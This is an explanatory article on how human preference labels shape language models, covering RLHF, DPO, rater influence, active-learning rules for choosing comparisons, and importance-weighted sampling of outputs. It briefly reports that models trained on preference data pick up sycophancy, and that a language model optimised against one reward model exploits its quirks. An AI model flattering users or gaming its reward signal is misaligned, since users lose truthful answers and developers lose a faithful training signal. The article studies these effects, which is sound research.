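# Which model outputs human raters label, and how much a small rater pool shapes the model

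## How human ratings become model behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model that has only learned to predict the next word of internet text continues whatever text it receives, so it often fails to answer questions. Developers therefore train it on many questions with good answers (instruction tuning). They then pay people to compare pairs of its answers, and adjust the model towards the answers those people chose. Developers still rely on RLHF for tone, format and other qualities that are hard to specify, but they use newer methods for problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

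Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price of one human comparison of model outputs at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. At those rates, a small contract of $500,000 buys between 50,000 and 500,000 judgements, far fewer than the number of prompts a released model answers. Every developer therefore has a label budget, the number of judgements it can pay for, and must choose which outputs to have rated. The raters may also leave their own tastes in the model. How much that choice and those tastes matter depends on how training uses each judgement.

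### One comparison

Suppose a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The developer runs the model twice on this prompt and gets two different answers, because the model picks each word partly at random. One warmly acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and tells the user to settle on one or two main points. The other bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. (Lambert uses this prompt and the gist of both answers to illustrate style.) A rater, which here means any person who judges model outputs for training, reads both and clicks on the warm one. The prompt, the two answers and the click make up a preference pair.

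A rater's click records little about their judgment. Raters for the AI developer Anthropic once used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the training step kept only which answer won. A slight preference for the warm answer therefore produced the same training data as a strong one. The click also doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. The warm answer in our example is longer and more specific than the blunt one, and the rater may have preferred it for either of those qualities. The winning answer isn't necessarily correct either, since both answers in a pair can be wrong.

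### From a click to a score

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, gives every answer a hidden score and ties the chance of winning to the gap between two scores. If the warm answer has score r1 and the blunt one r2, the probability p that a rater picks the warm one is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

Equal scores give p = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Because p depends only on the gap, adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it.

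A reward model is a language model that outputs one such score instead of text. Developers usually take the instruction-tuned model, add a small final layer that produces a single number for a prompt and answer, and train it on preference pairs. The loss for each pair, the quantity that training tries to shrink, is −log p, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If it scores the warm answer 0.2 and the blunt one 0.5 before training, p is 0.43 and the loss is 0.85. Training shifts the parameters to raise the warm answer's score relative to the blunt one's. The size of the push on the gap between the scores is 1 − p, which is 0.57 here but only 0.12 once the warm answer leads by 2, so a choice that the reward model already predicts with confidence barely changes it.

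Training on the panicking user's two answers also changes how the reward model scores other texts, because it scores them all with the same parameters. If many pairs like ours raise the score of answers that acknowledge distress before giving advice, those answers will also score higher when the user has missed a flight or failed an exam, even on prompts that no rater saw. A few labels can therefore have wide effects, including unintended ones. If the warm answers in the data tend to be longer, for example, the reward model may end up rewarding length. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth) among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models.

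### From scores to a language model

In the reinforcement learning stage, the developer has the language model answer a set of prompts, scores each answer with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person judges these answers. OpenAI's researchers used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage when they built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

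If the score were the only target, the language model could drift into text that scores well and reads badly, such as repeated phrases, sudden switches of language or runs of special characters. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in the following form:

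new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose 73% of raters prefer a warm answer to a blunt one, which gives a fitted reward gap of 1, and the starting model is equally likely to give either. With β = 1, the optimal new model gives the warm answer 2.7 times as often as the blunt one, which matches the raters' split. With β = 0.1, it gives the warm answer about 22,000 times as often, so users would almost never see the answer that more than a quarter of raters preferred. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but a small β still pushes the model towards always giving the answer most raters prefer.

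The reward model is also only an estimate of what raters like. Lambert describes a test at Anthropic in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimised a language model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the language model's score from that reward model stopped carrying over to its score from the other. Both halves came from the same collection, so the late gains must have come from quirks in one half's labels or in the reward model trained on them.

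### The shorter route

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It runs the exact solution backwards. If the best new model is the starting model reweighted by exp(reward / β), then anyone who has the two models' probabilities can recover the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

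Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the last term, because the warm and blunt answers share a prompt. We put the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of r1 − r2. The loss −log p then depends only on the probabilities from the language model and the fixed starting model, so the developer can train directly on the clicks.

In DPO, each click for the warm answer raises its probability relative to that of the blunt one. Both probabilities may still fall, with the blunt answer's falling further, and Lambert reports that researchers do not fully understand where the lost probability goes. Basic DPO also does not score new answers during training, so a label affects unseen prompts only through the language model's own parameters. In RLHF, a reward model trained on the labels scores new answers one at a time. DPO has many variants, but Lambert considers the choice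 among them far less important than the initial model and the data.

### Which outputs, which people, which instructions

A developer could end up with a warm model through any of three decisions, which are easy to confuse.

The selection rule, often called an "acquisition function" in the technical literature, determines whether a rater sees the panicking user's prompt and which two of the many possible answers appear with it. Two equally warm answers would have shown almost nothing about how the rater judges bluntness. Developers generally prefer answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because models have different habits and comparisons of another model's answers are less useful for training it.

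Recruitment determines who is in the rater pool, meaning all the raters whose judgements enter one model's training. The pool may consist mostly of people who find reassurance kind, or mostly of people who find it tiresome.

Instructions can also affect which answer a rater chooses. A guideline that favours brevity may lead a rater to choose a blunt answer over a warm one they personally prefer. Developers and data vendors agree on long guidelines that set priorities and cover edge cases, but Lambert treats it as an open question whether professional raters follow them or their own values.

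Researchers who study a released model from outside see only the combined effect of the raters, their instructions and the prompts. A model's warmth could come from gentle raters, from instructions to favour gentle responses, or from prompts written largely by distressed users. To attribute the warmth to the raters, a researcher has to vary the raters while keeping the response pairs and the instructions the same.

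Some ratings come from an AI judge, a language model that stands in for human raters. It receives the prompt and both answers, often with a written principle to apply, and chooses one answer. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which draws its principles from a written list, was the earliest documented use of AI judges at scale. Lambert puts the cost of such a judgement below one cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels the reverse. For example, language models tend to favour their own answers when they judge, so consistently that collecting more labels will not remove the error. Researchers also use AI judges to simulate raters in experiments. This makes large experiments affordable, but a single AI judge that labels ten thousand pairs is closer to one very consistent rater than to a crowd.

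### Two reasons for an even split

Suppose the reward model gives p = 0.5 for our pair before it has trained on any labels about anxious users. That figure reflects only a lack of data. Perhaps nine raters in ten would choose the warm answer, and a few dozen labels would show this. This is model uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about raters' preferences that more labels could reduce.

Now suppose that 1,000 raters have judged the pair and 500 have chosen each answer. The reward model's estimate of p is still 0.5, but it is now accurate to within about three percentage points, and another 1,000 labels from the same kinds of people would hardly change it. The even split reflects rater disagreement, which means differences between raters that remain however many labels the developer collects.

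A reward model with one score per answer can give a probability near 0.5 both when it has too little data to predict which answer raters prefer and when raters are split. A developer who sends every pair near 0.5 to raters will therefore spend part of the label budget on questions that more labels cannot settle. Disagreement is common enough for this to matter. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, though haste and mistakes presumably account for some of the disagreement. The Bradley-Terry fit treats all disagreement as noise around a single score and does not record which rater preferred which answer.

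### Influence

A rater's influence is the change in a model's behaviour that would follow if the developer removed or altered that rater's labels. To measure it exactly, the developer would train the model once on all the labels and once without that rater's, then compare how the two versions behave, such as how often they give warm answers to anxious users. Both runs would need repeating, because chance in training can make two models differ slightly even when their labels are identical.

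Researchers who measure a rater's influence also need to state how they altered that rater's labels. Removing the labels shrinks the dataset slightly. Flipping them makes each one count as evidence for the opposite choice, which is normally a much bigger change. Replacing them with another rater's choices on the same pairs keeps the amount of data constant and isolates the difference between the two raters.

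Retraining a large model to measure each rater's effect costs too much, so researchers estimate it. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) calculate how fast a reward model's parameters would change if one label counted very slightly more in training. They use this to estimate how the model's loss on a chosen set of test comparisons would change. The estimate covers only the reward model. The language model is then trained using reinforcement learning and the drift penalty, so a label that shifts the reward model's scores may change the released model's answers a lot or hardly at all.

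The number of raters is a poor guide to how much any one of them shapes the model. If 50 raters share 10,000 labels equally, each supplies 200, or 2%. If one of them works full time and supplies 4,000, that person makes 40% of the judgements, though the pool still has 50 members. A rater's influence also depends on which prompts they judge and whether their choices differ from those the others would have made. If the busy rater chooses just as the others would have, replacing her labels with theirs changes nothing. But a rater with a 2% share who happened to judge every prompt from an anxious user could determine almost alone how the model talks to such people.

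In that last case, the rater's power came from how prompts were allocated, which is part of selection. Selection and influence both depend on how much one label changes the model. A selection rule designed to collect informative labels has to predict that change before the rater chooses, while a study of influence estimates it afterwards. If the rule works, raters get the pairs whose labels change the model most, so each label gives them more influence than it would under random sampling.

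## Choosing comparisons by model uncertainty: what the theory says

A selection rule based on model uncertainty ranks the unlabelled pairs by how much their labels are estimated to change the reward model. The developer sends the top-ranked pairs out for labelling, retrains the reward model with the new labels and ranks the remaining pairs again. This cycle, which statisticians call active learning, repeats until the label budget runs out.

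### Starting from the nearest tie

The simplest such rule selects the pairs whose outcome the reward model is least able to predict. If p is its probability that the first answer wins, the rule selects the pair with the highest

entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.693 at p = 0.5, 0.325 at p = 0.9 and zero when the outcome is certain. Another common rule selects the pair with the smallest predicted margin, which is the gap between the scores r1 and r2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, entropy falls steadily as that gap widens, so both rules rank pairs in the same order.

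These rules don't distinguish model uncertainty from rater disagreement. They also select near ties, which may carry almost no information even when a single consistent rater supplies every label.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose the reward is linear, meaning that an answer's score is a weighted sum of measurable features. In the simplest case, the only feature is warmth, and the developer wants to learn its weight, w. If the warm answer to the panicking user is warmer than the blunt one by x, their scores differ by wx, and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wx)).

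A click is informative about w if its probability depends strongly on w. The log-probability of a click for the warm answer is log p, which changes with w at the rate (1 − p)x. For a click on the blunt answer the rate is −px. Raters choose the warm answer with probability p, so the average squared rate is

p × (1 − p)²x² + (1 − p) × p²x² = p(1 − p)x²

Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information. It adds up over independent labels, and after many labels the variance of the estimated w is roughly one divided by the total. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use it to choose comparisons for reward models in *Reviving The Classics*. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for an even split, while x² grows as the answers become more different. In one dimension, increasing one factor decreases the other.

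Let w be 1.386, which means that raters choose the warmer answer 80% of the time when x = 1.

| Difference in warmth, x | p | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.245 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 1.73 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.136 |

The pair nearest to a tie is the least informative of the four. A developer would need about 23 labels on it to learn as much about w as from one label on the pair with x = 1.73. The near-tied answers are almost equally warm, so raters would choose each close to half the time whatever the value of w. Halving w would move p only from 0.57 to 0.53 for that pair, but from 0.92 to 0.77 for the pair with x = 1.73. At x = 3, raters choose the warm answer so reliably that most labels add little information.

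With a single feature, the most informative difference is the one at which the better answer wins about 92% of the time, whatever the value of w. The developer cannot find that difference exactly without knowing w, which the labels are meant to estimate. In practice, the rules use the current reward model's estimate of p, which may be badly wrong in the early rounds.

### Why a near tie can be the most informative pair

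Real reward models have many features, so the difference x becomes a list of differences, one per feature, and the information becomes a matrix, p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Each pair is informative about only one combination of the weights, the sum of each weight times the pair's difference on that feature.

Suppose two features, warmth and brevity, each have a weight of 1.386. A long, very warm answer leads a short, cold one by 2 on warmth but trails it by 2 on brevity. These differences cancel, so p = 0.5, and the information along this direction is 0.25 × (2² + 2²) = 2.0. If one answer led by 2 on both features, it would win 99.6% of the time, and the information along that direction would be only 0.03. The evenly matched pair is over 60 times as informative because it shows how much brevity raters will give up for warmth.

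Two nearly identical answers can also tie. If one leads by 0.1 on warmth and trails by 0.1 on brevity, p is again 0.5, but the information is 0.005, or 1/400 of that from the long and short answers. The entropy and margin rules rank the two ties equally.

Even the good tie leaves something out. It shows how raters trade warmth against brevity, but gives no information about whether they care a lot or a little about both. A second label on the same pair would not fill that gap. D-optimal design deals with this by scoring a whole set of pairs together, selecting the set that maximises

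det( sum over the set of p(1 − p)xxᵀ )

The determinant is zero if any combination of weights receives no information. Labeling the same pair of long and short answers twice therefore makes it zero. Replacing one of those labels with a label on a pair that differs only in warmth, by 1.73, raises the determinant to 0.229. Under the entropy rule, the developer would choose the duplicate instead, because its predicted probability of 0.5 is closer to a tie than the warmth pair's 0.92.

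One variant adds the information from past labels inside the determinant, so that new pairs fill gaps in the existing data. Another drops the factor p(1 − p) and measures only how varied the differences are. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance among the predictions of interest. Shen and colleagues favour D-optimality partly because the developer does not have to specify in advance which predictions matter.

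### Estimating what the model does not know

The information formula gives the value of a new label at a particular set of weights. Many rules also require a measure of the remaining uncertainty in the weights or the scores they produce.

One approach uses the reward model's last layer, which multiplies a long list of numbers computed from the prompt and answer by weights to produce the score. Shen and colleagues treat the numbers as fixed features and only the final weights as unknown. If the weights start with a normal distribution of variance v, their distribution after labelling is approximately normal, with covariance matrix

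C = (identity matrix / v + total information)⁻¹

This makes the last layer Bayesian, so each weight has a distribution instead of a single value. The standard deviation of a predicted gap is then √(xᵀCx). In the one-feature example, 100 labels on pairs with x = 1 give a total information of 16, so with a very wide starting distribution, the standard deviation of w is 1/√16 = 0.25. For a pair with x = 2, the predicted gap is 2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

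Another approach trains an ensemble, which is several reward models that learn from the same labels but start from different random parameters. Their predictions differ most where the labels leave it unclear which output raters would prefer. Training several full-sized models would take a lot of compute, so *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) keeps one language model frozen and trains small networks on its output, each with a few million parameters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design. It takes the average of the networks' scores as the estimate and sets upper and lower bounds a chosen number of standard deviations above and below it.

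The spread between the networks is meaningful only if training controls it. Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so two networks could make identical predictions from very different scores. Melikidze and colleagues penalise scores that drift away from zero so that such offsets don't look like uncertainty. They also use a penalty that fades over time to tie each network to its own random starting point, so that the networks don't all converge on the same solution. The bounds therefore depend partly on how strong the developer makes these penalties, and the width of an interval is not in itself a calibrated probability of error.

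An ensemble can separate the two causes of an even split. Expected information gain, the basis of a method called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), is

gain = entropy of the average p − average of the entropies of each p

Suppose four networks predict that a rater will prefer the warm answer with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the gain is the difference, 0.368. If all four networks predict an even split among raters, the gain is zero because their predictions are the same. The entropy rule would treat the two cases alike, since the average is 0.5 in both. The "disagreement" in the method's name is between models, and the method is designed to ignore disagreement between raters. When the uncertainty about the weights is normally distributed, choosing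 the set of pairs that reduces it most amounts to D-optimal design with past labels included.

Answer entropy is a cruder measure. It is the entropy of the language model's probabilities over all the answers it could write to a prompt, and developers can estimate it by sampling answers and averaging their negative log-probabilities. *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues that first keeps prompts with high entropy and then, among those, selects pairs with large predicted reward gaps. Answer entropy can be high even if the reward model is good at predicting which answers raters prefer. For example, a request for a poem has countless plausible answers, but the reward model may still rank them well.

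Belakaria and colleagues choose pairs based on the training update that a label would cause. The size of the update has two possible values, depending on which answer wins. Their rule selects pairs with a high ratio of the average size to the standard deviation. One version treats both outcomes as equally likely, and another weights them by the model's prediction.

### Choosing two answers out of many

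A developer who generates many answers to each prompt must also decide which two to show the rater. Researchers study this as a dueling bandit problem, in which an algorithm learns about a set of options by comparing two at a time.

Suppose the panicking user's prompt has four candidate answers. The warm answer has an estimated score of 2.0, with bounds of 1.5 and 2.5. A practical answer has an estimate of 1.8, with bounds of 1.3 and 2.3. The blunt answer has an estimate of 0, with bounds of −0.5 and 0.5. The fourth answer is a poem unlike anything raters have judged, with an estimate of 0.5 and bounds of −1 and 2. U and L are an answer's upper and lower bounds, and s(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The table applies the smallest-margin rule and five rules that Melikidze and colleagues implement.

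| Rule | How it selects answers i and j | Pair selected here |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | Minimise the gap between the estimated scores | Warm and practical |
| InfoMax | Maximise s(Uᵢ − Lⱼ) − s(Lᵢ − Uⱼ) | Blunt and poem |
| Double Thompson sampling | Draw a random score for each answer between L and U and take the highest; redraw until a different answer comes top | Warm and practical, over nine times in ten |
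| MaxMinLCB | Take the i whose lowest s(Lᵢ − Uⱼ) is highest, then the j that gives that lowest value | Warm and practical |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | Draw random scores and take the highest; redraw and take the lowest | Most often warm and blunt |
| DeltaUCB | Maximise s(Uᵢ − Lⱼ) | Warm and poem |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option while rarely choosing poor ones, so they tend to compare strong answers. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of possible win probabilities, regardless of the answers' quality. Melikidze and colleagues designed DeltaUCB and double reversed Thompson sampling on the hypothesis that a language model learns more when two answers differ greatly in quality than when either is very good. DeltaUCB therefore picks the pair with the largest optimistic quality gap. If the warm answer were as good as its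 upper bound and the poem as bad as its lower bound, the gap would be 3.5 and the warm answer would win 97% of the time.

The information formula only partly supports preferring wide gaps. In the warmth example, a wider gap helped until the better answer won 92% of the time, and then it hurt. DeltaUCB has no such turning point. It would rank two answers with well-known scores 10 points apart above every pair in the table, even though the reward model could already predict the result. The case for DeltaUCB depends on how the language model trains on the pair, which has to be tested by experiment.

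### What the theorems prove

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, ask how many labels it takes to identify the preferred answer in every pair of a fixed pool, with a chosen probability of success such as 95%. They assume that each pair has known, fixed features, that one set of true weights generates all the labels, and that no pair is an exact tie. They allow labels to be noisy, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

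Zhao and Jun's method computes a confidence interval for the reward gap of each pair. If the whole interval lies above zero, the winner is clear, and narrowing the interval further is wasteful even if it is wide. G-optimal design would still try to narrow it. After a warm-up stage, the algorithm runs in rounds. In each round, it drops the pairs whose winner is clear and allocates new labels to settle the rest. At the end, it collects fresh labels on every pair it used in those rounds and fits the final model to those fresh labels, because the confidence interval is valid only if earlier labels did not affect which pairs entered the data.

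The number of labels the algorithm needs, its label complexity, grows in proportion to

ρ* = lowest achievable value, over all ways of allocating labels, of the largest (variance of estimated gap × number of labels) / (true gap)² among the pairs

plus terms that depend mainly on the number of features, with logarithmic factors throughout. For a pool with a single pair, ρ* is 1 / (p(1 − p) × gap²), which is about 5 for a gap of 1 and about 400 for a gap of 0.1. Zhao and Jun call the result instance-dependent because ρ* reflects the difficulty of the actual pool, while earlier guarantees cover the worst possible one.

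They also prove a lower bound for any method that achieves the chosen success rate on every pool of this kind. The ρ* term exceeds this bound by at most a factor that grows with the largest true gap in the pool, from about 2.8 when that gap is 3 to about 51 when it is 6. The algorithm is therefore close to optimal in this term only when no pair is too one-sided.

These results describe how the label count scales and are of little use for setting a budget. With ten features, 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the formula for the warm-up stage alone calls for more than three million labels, or over 3,000 for each pair. Zhao and Jun also offer a simpler greedy rule that skips the warm-up and selects the pair with the largest

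width of confidence interval on either side of the estimate − size of estimated gap

They analyse this rule in one special case, where each pair differs in a single feature that no other pair shares. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A G-optimal method keeps cycling through all d pairs until the winner of the hardest pair is clear, which requires on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops collecting labels for each pair once its winner is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the greedy rule needs 200 labels and the G-optimal method needs 10,000.

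Zhao and Jun motivate their work with the idea that near ties are informative. This is true in this special case, because no other pair shares the near tie's feature, so only labels on the near tie itself can settle it. In the one-feature warmth example, though, labels on any pair can reveal the sign of w, which settles all the others. The greedy rule is sensible there too. The interval's width and the estimated gap are both proportional to x, so while the sign of w is in doubt, the rule selects the pair with x = 3 rather than the near tie.

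Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, study a different goal, which is to keep regret low. Prompts arrive one at a time, and for each the algorithm proposes two answers and decides whether to request a label. Regret is the amount by which the first proposed answer falls short of the best available one, summed over all prompts. Ji and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in known, bounded features, that p always changes with the reward gap at some minimum rate, and that on every prompt the best answer's reward exceeds that of any worse answer by at least Δ > 0.

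Ji and colleagues' algorithm requests a label only if the two answers differ in a direction that past labels have not covered well. With one feature, the uncertainty about a pair with x = 1 is roughly 1/√n after n labels on similar pairs, so a threshold of 0.1 ends the labelling after about 100 labels. The same reasoning limits the total number of labels when there are d features. Ji and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most on the order of d²/Δ and the number of labels at most on the order of d²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap. Neither bound grows with the number of prompts. A summary of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning calls the regret bound instance-dependent, but it depends on the instance only through d and Δ.

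The Δ in the denominator is a serious limitation. A gap ten times smaller makes the bound on labels a hundred times larger, and a language model can easily write two answers that differ by one barely noticeable word. The developer must also know Δ in advance to set the threshold, and Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values.

Their practical method for language models, ADPO, measures uncertainty differently. It requests a human label when the gap between the two answers' rewards, as DPO defines them, is small, and otherwise trains on the model's own predicted label. (The formula in the 2024 paper reverses this inequality, but the surrounding text is clear.) In the warmth example, the theorem's rule would count the pair with x = 3 as the most uncertain, whereas ADPO's rule would select the near tie with x = 0.2. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not directly apply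 to ADPO.

### Features and raters outside the theorems

Both sets of theorems assume that the features are fixed and sufficient to explain raters' choices. Training the whole reward model changes its features, so information collected about the old weights may no longer apply. Freezing the language model avoids that problem, but small networks trained on top cannot learn a distinction that its output does not contain. If raters penalise false claims and no feature tracks truth, more labels will narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong weights. Developers may also select pairs with one model and train another on the labels. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, train their final reward model separately from the ensemble that selects pairs, so a label that resolved the ensemble's uncertainty may add little to the final model.

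The theorems also treat the rater pool as one consistent, if noisy, rater, so every label on a pair has the same probability of favoring a given answer. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's raters was within the 60% to 75% range that Melo and colleagues describe as typical. If half the pool likes warmth and the other half dislikes it equally strongly, the pool's true gap is zero, which Zhao and Jun's theorem excludes. A slight majority meets the theorem's assumption but takes many more labels to detect than a large one. By the single-pair formula, finding the preferred answer takes about 140 times as many labels when 52% of raters prefer it as when 75% do. A developer may not want to pay for that many labels to learn which taste has a narrow majority in one pool.

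Labels from the same person also share that person's tastes. If 50 raters supply 200 labels each, the theorems assume 10,000 independent draws, but on a question of taste, the evidence about people in general may be closer to that from 50 independent labels. The intervals are then too narrow, and a selection rule may stop collecting labels too early. Zhao and Jun mention a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues that allows for differences in raters' expertise. Unlike a difference in expertise, a difference in taste can't justify trusting one rater more than another.

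### Filling a batch

Many rules are also designed for a model that updates after every label. Retraining that often would be too slow, so developers send out large batches for many raters to label in parallel. If 300 of the prompts in the pool come from people who are anxious about a presentation, and the ensemble is equally uncertain about all of them, expected information gain ranks all 300 near the top. A few labels might resolve most of that uncertainty, but the whole batch goes out before the model can be updated on any of them.

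D-optimal design can account for overlap because it scores the batch as a whole, but there are far too many possible batches to check. Shen and colleagues use an approximation that starts with all the pairs included. For each pair, they calculate how quickly the determinant would change if that pair counted slightly less, and they keep the pairs with the largest effect. Near-copies in a large cluster each have a small effect because the others already cover the same direction.

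Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety. It builds a batch one pair at a time, selecting the pair that maximises

expected information gain + β × entropy of the chosen prompts, including this one

Entropy here measures how widely the chosen prompts are spread across the language model's feature space, and β sets how much that spread counts (it has nothing to do with the drift penalty in RLHF). For the purpose of ranking, the entropy term for a prompt reduces to

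log D − ψ(n + 1) / number of dimensions

D is twice the distance from the prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour among all prompts, labelled or not, for a fixed k, so it is large for isolated prompts. The count n covers the already chosen prompts within half of D, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. Choosing one presentation prompt raises n for its close neighbours and lowers their rank, so the next pick is more likely to come from elsewhere. Melo and colleagues measure D across the whole pool because the few prompts chosen early on are a poor guide to where prompts cluster, and a measure based only on those could select duplicates.

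Updating the count requires neither new labels nor retraining. The ensemble's information gains stay the same until the raters return the batch.

The entropy term depends only on the prompts, so some redundancy can remain. Prompts about a missed flight and a failed exam may be far apart in feature space, but comparing a warm answer with a blunt one would measure the same rater preference in both cases. The term also favours isolated prompts, which may be isolated because hardly anyone writes anything like them.

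## Choosing outputs by importance, and deciding which need a human

A rule based on model uncertainty takes no account of how many people ask a question or what a wrong answer would cost them. A developer who wants to consider both can rank questions by

value of a label = times the question comes up × cost of a wrong answer × chance that the label changes the answer

The first two factors make up the question's importance. The third depends on how uncertain the model is, because one more label rarely changes an answer that already has plenty of evidence. Suppose a developer can pay for a label on only one of three questions, and counts the harm of mildly annoying one user as 1.

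| Question | Times asked | Cost | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to end a work email | 10,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Whether two medicines are safe together | 20 | 500 | 0.05 | 500 |
| How to finish a limerick | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The email would rank first by frequency alone and the limerick by uncertainty alone, but the medicines question ranks first when frequency, uncertainty and harm are multiplied together. That result depends on a guess about how much harm a wrong answer would do. If the harm for the medicines question were 150 instead of 500, the email would rank first. The limerick would stay last even if its harm were thirty times higher.

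A label on one pair of medicines may improve answers about other pairs, so the count should include every question the label would affect. Labels can also make answers worse, so the chance of spoiling an answer should be subtracted from the chance of correcting it. If a label has a 5% chance of correcting the answer about the medicines and a 3% chance of spoiling it, the net chance is 2% and the value falls to 200.

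### Estimating importance

Usage logs show how often common questions come up, but a random sample of them contains few serious cases. OpenAI had this problem when it built a classifier to flag sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment in its models' inputs and outputs. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts would contain about four involving self-harm and two involving hateful threats.

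Some failures are much rarer and more serious. If one prompt in a million leads a model to give lethal advice, a random sample of 100,000 logged prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such case. A service that answers ten million prompts a day would still give such advice about ten times daily. Even a complete log contains no failures from a feature that the developer hasn't released.

Harm categories are only a rough guide to how much harm an output could do, because they describe the text and not its consequences. OpenAI's classifier predicts the five broad categories and three of their most severe forms: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. Markov and colleagues note that their scheme counts "I will kill you" as violence, though it may be harmless in a novel. Harmful outputs can also fall outside all five categories, as wrong advice about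 medicines does.

A pharmacist could judge the harm from that advice far better. But experts have time to rate only a few questions, and a figure such as 500 is still a guess. Experts are also likely to think first of the kinds of accident they have seen, which may not be the kinds a language model causes.

A classifier can extend such judgements to millions of outputs, but it also learns accidental patterns from its training data. An early version of OpenAI's classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Another gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. False alarms like these waste labels, but raters can correct them. Missed cases do more harm, because an output that the classifier wrongly scores as harmless may never reach a rater.

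Markov and colleagues guarded against this by selecting text in several ways. They drew a large random sample of production text, masked personal information and scored every item with their latest classifier. They then sent three groups of items for labelling: some chosen at random, some with high scores in at least one category, which suggested importance, and some with scores near 0.5, which suggested the model was uncertain. They also limited how much any one kind of text could dominate by sampling each kind in proportion to the square root of its count. A kind with 10,000 candidates therefore supplied ten times as many items as one with 100, instead of a hundred times as many.

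A test of this procedure compared two classifiers, one trained with it and the other with random sampling. Both started with 6,000 labelled public examples, and each of three rounds added about 2,000 labels from a pool of 500,000 production texts. About 40% of the items that the procedure selected contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the selected items and 0.03% of the random ones, or about 13 examples per round compared with less than one. The classifier trained on the selected items improved more in every category.

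The experiment didn't compare high-scoring items with uncertain ones, so it can't show which helped more. The results for the rarest categories may also be unreliable. The validation set held about 5,500 production texts, and a random sample of that size would contain only one or two hateful threats.

For cases that hardly appeared in production text, Markov and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write examples from templates. One template for self-harm specified the narrator, the time of the act and the type of text. Staff also tried to make each new classifier fail before its release. Both methods can find failures that are missing from the logs, but only if somebody thinks to look for them. The classifier got worse when the researchers added twice as much unchecked synthetic text as they had labelled data.

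People labelled the production text for that 2022 system. In several newer systems, AI judges label most of the data and a more reliable labeller labels selected items.

### Correcting for the selection

Raw error rates from outputs selected by importance misstate the model's overall error rate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are high-stakes. Raters label all 50 and find 10 errors. They also label a random 95 of the other 950 and find 5 errors. The raw error rate is 15 out of 145, or 10.3%. But each of the 95 represents ten outputs, so the 5 errors represent 50. Adding the 10 high-stakes errors gives an estimated 60 errors in 1,000 outputs, or 6.0%.

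This correction is called inverse-probability weighting. If a developer has probability q of requesting a label on an output, that label counts 1/q times. Here q is 1 for the high-stakes outputs and 0.1 for the others, so the weights are 1 and 10. Since q times 1/q is 1, each output counts once on average, whatever the value of q.

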